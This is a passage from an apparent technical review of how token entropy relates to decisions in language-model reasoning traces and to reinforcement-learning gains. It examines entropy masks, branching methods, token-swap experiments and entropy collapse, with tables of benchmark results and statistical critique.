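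Comparing many traces of the same question can reveal small effects of this kind. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and ran only one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the change in the share of "yes" answers within each group. One continuation gives almost no information about a single sentence, but the average over a large group can be fairly precise.

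Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the share of "yes" answers on all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, although 99% of traces containing it ended in "no". By the time the model writes that sentence, the preceding text has already determined the answer. This method measures only the average effect of a type of sentence, which may differ from its effect in any particular trace.

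### Branching where entropy is high

Search methods can test where the important choices are. A model can return to chosen positions in an existing solution and continue differently, instead of writing several solutions from scratch. If high-entropy tokens mark the important choices, branching at them should find more correct answers than branching elsewhere.

*Think Twice Before You Write* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that branching at high-entropy tokens raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.2% to 99.6%. However, the first figure is for a single attempt, while the second allows up to 23 attempts with checks for correctness. If the model had an 84.2% chance of solving each problem, three independent attempts would also solve 99.6% of them at least once. Repetition would help less than that in practice because problems vary in difficulty, but the comparison still doesn't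 separate the benefit of branching at uncertain tokens from the benefit of trying again.

The method also puts the model's most probable token at the branching point. If the first attempt already had that token there, the branch is another continuation from the same prefix. Li and colleagues, who examined the 50 spikes in uncertainty, report gains of up to 4.6% from branching, but they compare it with greedy decoding and use larger models to choose the best branch.

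Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, compare different branching positions with the same computing budget. Their pass rate is the share of problems for which at least one branch reaches the correct answer. They also measure how far apart the branching points are, as a fraction of the trace's length:

| Where the search branches | Pass rate | Distance to nearest other point | Average distance between points | Pairs within 5% of the trace | Pairs within 10% |
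|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 10.0% | 0.157 | 0.337 | 8.9% | 16.4% |
| Equal intervals | 13.3% | – | – | – | – |
| Steps that receive most attention | 14.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 12.0% | 0.106 | 0.251 | 23.6% | 35.3% |
| Highest-entropy sentences | 17.3% | 0.130 | 0.296 | 12.9% | 25.3% |

Branching at the highest-entropy tokens did slightly better than branching at random but worse than branching at equal intervals. Yu and colleagues attribute the worse result to the most uncertain tokens often occurring close together, so that the search keeps returning to the same short passage. For the sentence method, they average the entropy of each sentence's tokens and branch at the start of the sentences with the highest averages. These points are less clustered than the highest-entropy tokens but more clustered than random points.

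Clustering can't be the whole explanation, since random positions were the least clustered of the three kinds Yu and colleagues measured but had the lowest pass rate. Branching at the start of a sentence also lets the model make every choice in the sentence again. Branching at the last of several uncertain words keeps all the earlier ones, and if those have already committed the model to a method, the new branch can vary only the details.

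The token method also produced the most varied text immediately after the branching points. The average difference in meaning between neighbouring branches was 0.1065, compared with 0.1049 for the sentence method and 0.0796 for random positions. But fewer of the token method's branches led to a correct answer, so variation in the text right after a token is poor evidence that the token affects the outcome.

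The differences in pass rate may be partly chance. All five rates are consistent with whole numbers of successes out of 150, as five runs over 30 problems would give. If so, the sentence method succeeded 26 times and the token method 18 times, which is not a large gap. When the researchers used the same strategies to generate training data for a three-billion-parameter model, the sentence method gave the best average accuracy on MATH500, 63.5% compared with 61.3% for the token method. But the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was almost the same for the sentence method (81.7%) and random branching (81.6%).

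### Measuring both on the same traces

A token-level test can find the word where two outcomes separate, while a sentence-level test can show that a plan matters even if the model could have started it with several different words. None of these studies ran both tests on the same traces. Zhao and colleagues tested tokens in a base model's short responses, and Bogdan and colleagues tested sentences in reasoning models' long traces.

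To compare the two directly, one could estimate V at every sentence boundary, then at every token in the sentences where V changes most. Sampling 100 continuations from every token of a 4,208-token trace would take about 420,000 continuations. Sampling 100 at each of the 144 sentence boundaries first would take about 14,400, and testing every token in ten of those sentences would add about 29,000. The second stage also needs new continuations at the sentence boundaries, because choosing the largest estimated changes also selects for large sampling errors.

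If V changes mostly at one token, the choice happens there, but if it changes a little at each of many tokens, the choice is spread over the whole sentence. Researchers would also have to branch from the probable alternatives at each token, since forking value can't be measured from a single path. They could then check whether ranking by token entropy or by sentence entropy finds more forking value for the same number of tokens. They should rank sentences by total entropy as well as by Yu and colleagues' average, because forking values add up over a sentence, and an average can underrate a long sentence that contains several forks.

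## Does reinforcement learning get its gains from high-entropy tokens?

Wang and colleagues' main evidence that high-entropy tokens matter is that training on only the top 20% worked at least as well as training on all tokens. They conclude that these tokens account for nearly all of the gains from RLVR, and also say that they determine the direction of the reasoning. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a model could learn enough from these tokens even if most of them don't determine the direction of the reasoning.

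### How the mask works

The method builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Like GRPO, DAPO gives every token in a response the same advantage A. It also skips questions where the sampled responses are all correct or all wrong, because their advantages are zero. For each token, DAPO calculates r, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the response. The clip function limits r to between 0.8 and 1.28, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction.

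Wang and colleagues add a gradient mask m, which is 1 for tokens in the top 20% by entropy and 0 for all others:

J = (1/N) Σ m_t · min(r_t·A, clip(r_t, 0.8, 1.28)·A)

The sum covers all N tokens in a batch, and training adjusts the model to increase J. The entropy cut-off also applies to the batch as a whole.

The mask affects only which tokens the model learns from. The model still generates complete responses, and the masked tokens remain in the prefix for everything that follows them. Training on 20% of tokens can also change the probabilities of the other 80%, because the network uses the same parameters at every position.

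### The original results

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with and without the mask. They tested each model on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses to every question, and report the average accuracy in per cent:

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% | Change | Change on AIME 2024 | Change on AIME 2025 | Increase in response length |
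|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | +4.10 | +7.71 | +11.04 | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | +2.99 | +5.21 | +4.79 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | +0.53 | +1.25 | +0.83 | 37% |

On the 32B model, the two AIME sets account for about three quarters of the average gain. Each has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average as MATH500, where the score rose by half a point from an already high 94.36%. The gain of 11.04 points on AIME 2025 is equivalent to solving a little over three more problems on average. The results table has no error bars, so it's hard to tell how much another training run would change these figures. The apparent trend with model size is uncertain for the same reason, and it is based on only three models.

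The exact share of tokens used for training seems to matter little. On the 8B model, training on the top 10%, 20% or 50% gave similar accuracy. On the larger models, 10% did slightly worse than 20%, and using all tokens did clearly worse. Training on the bottom 80% substantially lowered accuracy, but Wang and colleagues show that result only for the 8B model, where the mask brought almost no gain.

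They also tested the 32B models, which were trained mainly on math, on a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench. The models trained on only the 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest entropy did better than the one trained on all tokens. This makes it less likely that the mask only helps a model fit its training problems.

The evidence beyond Qwen models is weak. Llama-3.1-8B at first solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-32B before starting reinforcement learning on the remaining 7,398 problems. The masked version scored higher on AIME 2024, but both versions scored so low that the researchers find this result less convincing than the Qwen results.

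### Would any fifth of the tokens do?

The variants above all select tokens by entropy rank. Testing whether entropy is what makes a subset useful also requires training on a random 20% of tokens. Li and colleagues, who compared attention entropy with token entropy, ran this control on Qwen3-8B-Base. In their first set of experiments, training on a random 20% gave 42.60% accuracy, compared with 43.55% for training on all tokens.

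Training on a random subset of tokens works because it estimates the same update as training on all of them. Every token has the same chance of selection, so the gradient from a random fifth of the tokens is, on average, a fifth of the full gradient. The optimizer can compensate for the smaller size, so the main drawback is extra noise, and with thousands of tokens per response, training can tolerate some of it. Successful training on 20% of tokens is therefore poor evidence that the other 80% provide no useful training signal.

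Li and colleagues also trained on the top 20% by token entropy, in a second set of experiments with more data. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the variation between repeated runs:

| Tokens used | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 ± 0.89 | 34.24 ± 1.07 | 25.69 ± 1.41 | 71.80 ± 1.31 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 ± 0.96 | 32.83 ± 1.33 | 22.94 ± 1.52 | 70.91 ± 1.13 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |
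| Top 20% by token entropy | 1.84 ± 1.34 | 33.67 ± 0.46 | 27.47 ± 1.52 | 74.41 ± 0.98 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |

The averages agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that the mask makes little difference at this model size. But training on high-entropy tokens gave lower scores than training on random ones on AIME, where they saw the largest gains with bigger models. The AIME scores are very low in all three rows, so the reversal may be weak evidence about a stronger model, but it does show that the pattern of gains can change with the training set-up.

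### Why near-certain tokens teach little

The mathematics of the softmax gives a simpler reason why training can drop many low-entropy tokens. Training changes a token's probability by changing the scores z that the network gives to all tokens. If the sampler drew token v, the gradient of ln p_v with respect to the score z_j is

1 − p_j if j = v, and −p_j otherwise.

Its squared length, which measures how strongly this draw pushes on the scores, is

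(1 − p_v)² + Σ_{j≠v} p_j² = 1 − 2p_v + Σp²

To get the average over possible draws, weight this by p_v and add up over all v:

1 − 2Σp² + Σp² = 1 − Σp²

The average squared push, before the advantage scales it, is therefore the fork probability C.

A position with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 contributes about 1/25 as much to the update as a 50/50 choice. If Wang and colleagues measured entropy in nats, more than half of the tokens in their Qwen3-8B sample contribute even less. These tokens barely affect the update, whatever their role in the reasoning.

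Drawing an unlikely token has a large effect even at a low-entropy position. In the 0.99/0.01 example, the squared length is 0.0002 if the sampler draws the likely token and 1.96 if it draws the unlikely one, so nearly all of the training signal at that position comes from the 1% of draws that pick the unlikely token.

The size of the push depends only on the probabilities, so a choice between "thus" and "so" can produce as large a push as a choice between two methods. The difference appears after averaging over many responses. If Q_j is the success probability after token j and V is the success probability before it, the average gradient for the score of token j, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, is

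p_j(Q_j − V)

The average push from training is zero for two synonyms that lead to equal success rates. Training rewards a word like "thus" in some responses and penalizes it in others, and the pushes cancel. For two equally likely methods with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the average push is 0.15 towards the better method and 0.15 away from the worse one. For a mistake that has a probability of 1% and reduces the success rate from 0.9 to zero, the average push is only about 0.009 in each direction. High-entropy positions can therefore produce large average pushes, but many of them may produce only noise that cancels out.

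Zhao and colleagues measured C on Qwen3-8B-Base. The top 20% of tokens, which the mask keeps, account for about 69% of the total squared push in correct responses and 55% in wrong ones. The bottom 60% account for roughly 8% and 15%. The measurements include only four candidate tokens per position, so they understate C where the model is most uncertain. The results support dropping the most confident tokens, but a 20% mask also removes a middle group with a noticeable share of the push.

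Squared lengths are only a rough guide to the total update. They can be added together if the gradients from different tokens are unrelated, but many small gradients in the same direction can outweigh a few large ones that cancel. Passing the gradients from the scores back through the network to its parameters can also strengthen one token's effect and weaken another's.

### What the optimizer changes

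A small gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small training step, because the usual optimizer, Adam, divides the running average of each parameter's gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size. Zhao and colleagues prove that, if gradients aren't clipped, multiplying them all by the same constant throughout training leaves Adam's steps unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny numerical term.

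Adam rescales the gradient only after the tokens' contributions have been added together, so near-certain tokens in a mixed batch still contribute less than uncertain ones. But if training uses only near-certain tokens, Adam enlarges their combined gradient. Gradient size can therefore explain why removing those tokens from a mixture changes little, but it can't by itself explain why training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy works poorly.

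Training only on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy may work poorly because those tokens include too few of the choices that affect the answer. It may also be that rewarding tokens the model already prefers makes it more confident and stops it from trying alternatives. Wang and colleagues found much lower overall entropy in the run trained on these tokens, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

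Gradient size also doesn't explain why the mask improved the 32B model's results. Removing a small, useless contribution should leave accuracy about the same. If accuracy rose 11 points, either the removed tokens were harmful, training became more efficient in some other way, or the gain was largely luck.

Zhao and colleagues found that giving more weight to high-entropy tokens can make training more efficient, in that a parameter change of the same size has a greater effect on the model's output. They continued training from three checkpoints of the same run, once with the extra weight and once with all tokens weighted equally. After five steps, the version with the extra weight had moved the parameters no further, but its next-token probabilities had changed 1.4 to 2.3 times as much, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. At a checkpoint from an ordinary DAPO run, the ratio was only 0.86,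 so this advantage depends on the state of the model.

### A partial check on Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the 80/20 mask, using the script that Wang and colleagues had released. They compared it with DAPO and with their own method, CreditFilter, which lowers a token's weight gradually with its entropy rank. For a token at rank q within its response, where 0 is the most uncertain, the weight is

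w = max(2^(−q/λ), ε)

The weight halves every 10% of the ranking in correct responses and every 14% in wrong ones. The minimum weight, ε, is 0.1 for correct responses and zero for wrong ones. CreditFilter also reduces the reward for correct answers to questions the model usually solves, a step the researchers call damping. As a safeguard, it moves the weights back towards equal when the batch's average entropy rises above 1.5 nats.

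These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three late checkpoints. Each row is a single training run with the same order of training problems:

| Training rule | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, all tokens | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| 80/20 mask, released script | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| 80/20 rule on DAPO's settings, ranked over the batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| 80/20 rule on DAPO's settings, ranked within each response | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
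| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| CreditFilter with random ranks | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| CreditFilter with reversed ranks | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| CreditFilter's damping with equal token weights | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |

With the released script, the masked run scored about six points higher than the baseline on both AIME sets and no higher on MATH500. That AIME gain is larger than the one Wang and colleagues found on the same base model, but the baseline was weaker. Their DAPO run without a mask scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 and 25.4% on AIME 2025, higher than the masked run here. The two groups used different batch sizes, numbers of training steps and evaluation settings, so the mask may have compensated for a problem that only one set-up had.

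Besides the mask, the script also changes the weight decay, adds a short warm-up period, and uses an answer checker that accepts mathematically equivalent answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the selection rule alone to their DAPO settings. When they ranked tokens across the whole batch, as in the original method, accuracy fell below DAPO's on all three sets. Ranking them within each response instead raised accuracy by about eight points on the AIME sets and left it almost unchanged on MATH500.

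They attribute the difference to ranking tokens across a batch, which favours long, uncertain responses, which are often wrong, over short, confident, correct ones. Training then consists largely of discouraging wrong responses. Ranking within each response keeps the same fraction of tokens from every response, so the mask chooses only among tokens that have the same advantage.

The random and reversed rankings seem to show that the entropy order matters. Results were 5 to 10 points above DAPO with true ranks and 1 to 4 points above it with random ranks. With reversed ranks, which favour the most confident tokens, results were 6 to 14 points below DAPO and average entropy fell to 0.01 nats.

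However, these runs also use damping and the safeguard, so the run with damping and equal token weights is a closer comparison than DAPO. The run with reversed ranks did about as well as that one, scoring 1.9 points lower on MATH500 and AIME 2025 and 0.8 higher on AIME 2024. By this comparison, favouring confident tokens did little more harm than damping alone.

Random ranks scored 8 to 14 points higher than the equal-weight run, which is harder to explain. They give every token the same weight on average, so their expected update has nearly the same direction as one with equal weights. The safeguard may contribute, because it changes the size of the gradient when it switches on, and Adam takes time to adjust. But differences this large between two nearly equivalent rules also suggest that results vary a great deal from run to run.

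The repeated DAPO runs support the same conclusion. Over three orderings of the training problems, DAPO averaged 78.3% on MATH500, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the full CreditFilter method, which beat DAPO by an average of 7.7 points on MATH500, 10.5 on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025. The AIME gains are fairly secure, since CreditFilter's worst run beat DAPO's best on both sets. But these gains are for the whole method and can't be attributed to the entropy ranking alone. The results for the random and reversed rankings, and for both versions of the 80/20 rule, each come from a single run.

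### Does the mask work by making responses longer?

Masked training produced longer responses at all three model sizes in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Longer reasoning may help on hard problems, so the mask could raise accuracy by making the model reason for longer.

Zhao and colleagues suggest how this could happen. The tokens that finish a solution and put the final answer in a box usually have low entropy. When a correct response earns a reward, ordinary training reinforces these tokens too. A mask that gives them zero weight removes this pressure to stop. The model may then reason for longer, which gives it more chances to solve an AIME problem but also makes it more likely to run out of space.

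The rate of unfinished responses supports this account. At the last checkpoint, the model trained with the 80/20 rule applied within each response reached the 20,480-token limit without answering in 25.5% of its AIME 2024 responses and 20.8% of its AIME 2025 responses. The shares were 4.6% and 1.5% for DAPO, and 4.0% and 0.8% for CreditFilter, which keeps a small weight on closing tokens in correct responses.

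Length can't be the whole explanation. In Wang and colleagues' runs, responses grew most on the 14B model, but accuracy improved most on the 32B model. The 8B model's responses grew by more than a third with almost no improvement in accuracy. A direct test would be to mask only the closing tokens and train on everything else. If this produced most of the gain, the benefit would come from not training on a few low-entropy tokens, with no special role for the high-entropy ones.

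A method that produces longer responses also trains on more tokens per step, so comparisons at equal training steps are uneven. CreditFilter trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO over the same 400 steps. Zhao and colleagues report that CreditFilter still led at equal numbers of training tokens.

### Other ways to choose tokens

Entropy doesn't register which token the sampler drew. At a position with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both tokens get the same entropy, though the second gives a much larger push. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, combine the two kinds of information in a Relative Surprisal Index:

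RSI = 1 + ln p(token) / H

The index is positive if the token was less surprising than the average draw at that position and negative if it was more surprising. If two tokens split the probability 60/40, the likelier one has an index of 0.24 and the other −0.36. With a 99/1 split, the values are 0.82 and about −81. The method trains only on tokens whose index falls within a range around zero, so it drops both predictable tokens and very surprising ones.

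Lv and colleagues designed the rule to reconcile two earlier recommendations. One was to train on high-entropy tokens, and the other was to stop low-probability tokens from dominating the updates and making training unstable. These conflict because tokens sampled at high-entropy positions often have a low probability.

They motivate the index (RSI) with an identity. If training slightly raises the score of the sampled token, which has probability p, the logarithm of the gradient's length changes at a rate of −p. The logarithm of the entropy changes at a rate of −p·RSI, so the ratio of the first rate to the second is 1/RSI. The identity describes how gradient length and entropy change together at one position, but it contains no information about the answer, so it can't show that tokens with an index near zero matter more to the reasoning.

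The method improved accuracy on AIME and AMC, another mathematics competition, by 2 to 3 percentage points over GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Lv and colleagues also report that it outperformed the 80/20 mask and produced shorter responses than GRPO. If these results hold up, selecting tokens can improve accuracy without lengthening responses.

Li and colleagues also selected tokens by attention entropy. Training on the 20% with the most diffuse attention failed in five of eight runs, with very short responses, unstable lengths or incoherent reasoning. The other three runs reached 12.31% on AIME, about twice the all-token score, but this figure overstates the method's performance because it excludes the failed runs. Training on the 20% with the most concentrated attention was stable but averaged 31.72%, lower than training on a random 20%.

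These failures show that a subset of tokens can produce large gradients and still train a model poorly. The gradients from tokens with diffuse attention were often large, but their direction agreed poorly with the all-token update and varied over time. The failures aren't evidence against the 80/20 mask, because attention entropy selects different tokens.

Li and colleagues then kept all tokens and varied their weights. Shifting weight during training from tokens with concentrated attention to tokens with diffuse attention raised average accuracy from 34.39% to 37.15%. The opposite schedule reached 36.85%, so the average improvement doesn't depend much on which tokens get more weight first. The order mattered more on AIME, where the first schedule scored 9.75% and the second 3.78%.

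Another rule, SC-GRPO, shows the model a correct solution and gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities change as a result. In Zhao and colleagues' reproduction, it scored 83.8% on MATH500, 26.9% on AIME 2024 and 16.8% on AIME 2025, close to DAPO. This isn't a full test of the method, because they used a base model where the original work used a post-trained one. They say this change weakens the signal from the correct solution.

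### Can training show that a token is a decision?

A mask can work well even if most of the tokens it keeps are choices of wording. Suppose one in ten of the kept tokens affects the answer and the other nine are choices between synonyms. Over many responses, the updates from the synonyms tend to cancel, while those from the tokens that affect the answer accumulate. The mask works because it keeps most of the real forks, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' estimate that the top 20% of tokens hold well over half of the forking value.

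Like forking value, reinforcement learning misses decisions that the model makes with near certainty. If a model chooses a bad method 99.9% of the time, it will rarely sample a better one, so training will have almost no alternatives to compare with the bad method. A token's usefulness for training depends on whether the model tries alternatives, but a model can make a decision without trying any.

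Testing whether high-entropy tokens are useful for training because they are forks would require comparing two subsets with similar entropy and gradient size, one with large effects on the answer and one with small effects. Resampling could identify which tokens belong in each. If both subsets trained the model equally well, the benefit of the mask would have little to do with forks. The case for training on decisions would be much stronger if only the large-effect tokens trained it well.

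The nearest existing experiments are two preregistered ones by Papamichalis and Ruane, who had separated uncertainty about connectives from uncertainty about content. In the first, they ran GRPO six times on two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B to see which kind of entropy changed. Total entropy changed by only −0.05 ± 0.03 nats, too little to divide up meaningfully. In the second, they gave the model a bonus for total entropy, a bonus for entropy among content tokens only, or no bonus. They then measured how often at least one of eight attempts was correct:

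| Bonus | Final entropy (nats) | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 ± 0.025 | 39.6% ± 5.1 |
| Content entropy | 0.655 ± 0.026 | 38.0% ± 4.5 |
| Total entropy | 0.610 ± 0.029 | 43.2% ± 8.1 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit from the content bonus, even if exploring different content is much more useful than exploring different wording. In the six GRPO runs, the model solved only 3% to 9% of problems on a single attempt. If it had the same chance of solving every problem, between 47% and 78% of groups of eight responses would contain no correct answer. All advantages in such a group are zero, so the answer checker provides no training signal at any token.

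Neither experiment tested the 80/20 mask, and the null results don't contradict it. Papamichalis and Ruane say a more informative test would need five runs per condition and a model that solves over 30% of the problems on a single attempt. They have not yet run this test.

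## What does reinforcement learning change at these tokens?

Masked training shows which tokens a model can learn from, but that learning can change the model's next-token probabilities anywhere in a response. To find where, researchers run the model on the same text before and after training and compare the probabilities at every position.

Wang and colleagues compared entropy in this way on Qwen3-14B. After 1,360 training steps, 86.67% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy were the same as in the base model, against 20% expected by chance. Entropy also changed most where it was already high.

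This overlap doesn't show whether the model still makes the same choices. If training turns a 60/40 split between two methods into a 40/60 split, the entropy stays the same although the other method is now more likely. The overlap also depends only on ranks, so it would be 100% if training halved the entropy everywhere. The other 13% of positions aren't necessarily new forks, because a small change in entropy can push a position across the cut-off.

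### Why uncertain positions move more

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few processors, has a chapter titled "RL Edits Only Fork Tokens". A correlation between a position's entropy and how much RL changes the token distribution there would only weakly support that claim, because a near-certain distribution has little room to change.

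Suppose training raises the score of the more likely of two tokens by 0.5 relative to the other. A 60/40 split becomes about 71/29, while a 99/1 split becomes 99.4/0.6. The same change in scores shifts the probabilities by 11 percentage points in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If training changed the scores by this amount at every two-token position, ranking the positions by entropy or by change in probability would give the same order.

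Adding random noise to the network's parameters would give a fairer baseline. If the noise changed the token probabilities by the same average amount as training did, researchers could measure how strongly entropy predicts change when nothing has been learned. Only a stronger correlation after training would show that training targets uncertain positions.

### Counting the changed positions

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) counts the positions where training changes the model's most probable token. The base model answers the MATH-500 problems under greedy decoding, and at each position the researchers check which token the trained model ranks first. Where the top token changes, they also record whether the new one was already among the base model's five most probable. The models were trained with either GRPO or PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

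| Base model and training | New choice from the base model's top five | New choice from outside it | Entropy at top-five changes, relative to unchanged positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 7.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 8.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 9.4 times |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 12.6 times |

The new choice is usually the base model's second choice, with an average rank between 2.14 and 2.39. Akgül and colleagues write that they found no new choices from outside the top five, but their figures include a few, about one token in 800 with PPO.

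Some of the difference in entropy is again expected. Reversing a 55/45 split between two tokens takes a change of 0.2 in the gap between their scores, while reversing a 99/1 split takes 4.6. Counting only changes of first choice is therefore biased towards positions where the base model's top two tokens were nearly tied. It also misses large changes that leave the first choice the same, such as a rise in its probability from 51% to 95%.

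*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compares the whole next-token distribution before and after reinforcement learning, using responses that the trained model wrote. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.693, when they have no token in common. On AIME 2024 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for Qwen2.5-32B trained with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe, and at more than 83% for a version trained with DAPO. The average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end.

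These figures partly reflect the sampler. Meng and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a limit of 70% and calculated the divergence after applying it. If the top token has a probability of 0.71, the sampler can draw only that token. If training lowers the probability to 0.69, the sampler can also draw a second token with a probability of 0.31. The divergence is then 0.12, which counts as high by their threshold of 0.1, although the network's own probabilities have barely changed. A fall from 0.99 to 0.75 would give a divergence of zero, because the sampler could still draw only the top token. They repeated the count with full distributions and found that the changes were still sparse, but the truncation could affect which positions count as changed.

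Where the DAPO model diverged strongly from the base model, the base model's entropy ranged from low to high, so training had overridden some confident predictions. SimpleRL's changes were more concentrated at high-entropy positions. The upper clipping limit seems to affect where the changes fall. In two DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run with a limit of 1.28 had a larger share of its changes at low-entropy positions than the run with a limit of 1.2. A higher limit lets an improbable token gain more probability before it stops contributing to the update. Whether reinforcement learning mainly changes high-entropy tokens therefore depends on the algorithm and its settings.

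### Swapping tokens between the models

If the trained model is more accurate because it chooses different tokens, copying those choices into the base model's responses should raise accuracy. Akgül and colleagues let the base model write under greedy decoding but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy then matched the trained model's exactly.

Inserting the trained model's token wherever the two models disagree necessarily reproduces the trained model's greedy response, because the base model already chooses the same token everywhere else. The experiment shows that this takes few insertions, about 1% to 4% of tokens. As a control, the researchers inserted random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens, which did no better than leaving the response alone. The control shows that the new tokens have to be good ones, but it gives little evidence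 about whether the positions are special.

In their second, more informative experiment, they inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the base model's entropy was above 1.2 nats, whether or not the two models disagreed. That threshold is higher than the entropy of an even split between three tokens. The base model kept its own choice everywhere else, so the combination could have fallen short of the trained model. It matched the GRPO-trained 7B model, came close to the PPO-trained one, and improved on the base model in the other two cases. Much of the gain can therefore come from changes at very uncertain positions. However, the trained model still supplied the tokens, so entropy helped to find where to intervene but not what to write.

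Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the two models in both directions, using random sampling. At each position, they calculated the divergence between the models. If it was above a threshold, they drew the next token from the other model instead of the one writing the response. After a set number of swaps, the model writing the response finished it alone. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B at the number of swaps that roughly closed the accuracy gap. The counts leave out swaps that produced the same token.

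| Training and test set | Trained model's tokens in base responses | Base model's accuracy | Base model's tokens in trained responses | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
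| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

Unlike the greedy result, this one is not guaranteed. Small differences remain at all the positions below the threshold, and over a thousand or more tokens they could have added up and changed the accuracy, but they evidently had little effect.

The swaps still don't identify single decisive tokens. On AIME 2024, the 38 SimpleRL swaps raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points, an average of less than half a point each, and the 280 DAPO swaps raised it by an average of about 0.13 points each. Accuracy also rose smoothly with the number of swaps, which Meng and colleagues take as evidence that the gains are spread over many decision points. But each point on the curve averages 32 responses to each of 30 problems, so the curve would look smooth even if every response had one decisive token, as long as its position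 varied between responses.

Many of the swapped pairs look interchangeable, and Meng and colleagues conclude that even equivalent wordings can lead to different reasoning. The experiment can't establish this, because it measures the effect of all the swaps together. A few substantive swaps could produce the whole effect while the synonyms do nothing. Resampling after each swapped token would show which swaps matter.

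### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning often makes a model more certain overall. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Without countermeasures, average token entropy fell sharply at the start and then continued towards zero, a pattern called entropy collapse. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The researchers fitted the relation between the two with

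R = −a·exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is average entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy runs out, R reaches b − a, which they interpret as a ceiling. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs predicted final accuracy to within about 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. A good fit doesn't show that a model pays for accuracy with entropy, since any two quantities that change quickly and then level off will lie close to a smooth curve. Cui and colleagues also note that other training set-ups have produced different patterns.

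They explain the fall with a result about the softmax. If an update changes the score of token i by Δz_i, its probability changes by about p_i times the difference between Δz_i and the average change. Putting this into the entropy formula gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz)

The covariance is over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is positive when the tokens that were already likely gain the most, and entropy then falls. Under the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the score of a token changes by the learning rate η times its probability p times its advantage A, so

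ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(ln p, p·A)

Suppose the model chooses between two methods with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and they succeed 70% and 20% of the time, respectively. The average success rate is 60%, so the advantages are 0.1 and −0.4. The covariance is 0.035, and entropy falls by 0.035η. It keeps falling throughout training because the model already favors the better method. If the success rates are reversed, so that the rarer method is better, entropy rises by the same amount at first. It keeps rising until the methods are equally likely, then falls as the better one becomes more likely.

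The derivation gives every token after every prefix its own adjustable score, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all tokens and prefixes. Cui and colleagues checked the formula on Qwen2.5-7B by treating each whole response as a single choice and found that the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. This result supports the general mechanism but doesn't test it at individual tokens.

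For their training method, they score each token in a batch by a simpler product:

(ln p − average ln p) × (A − average A)

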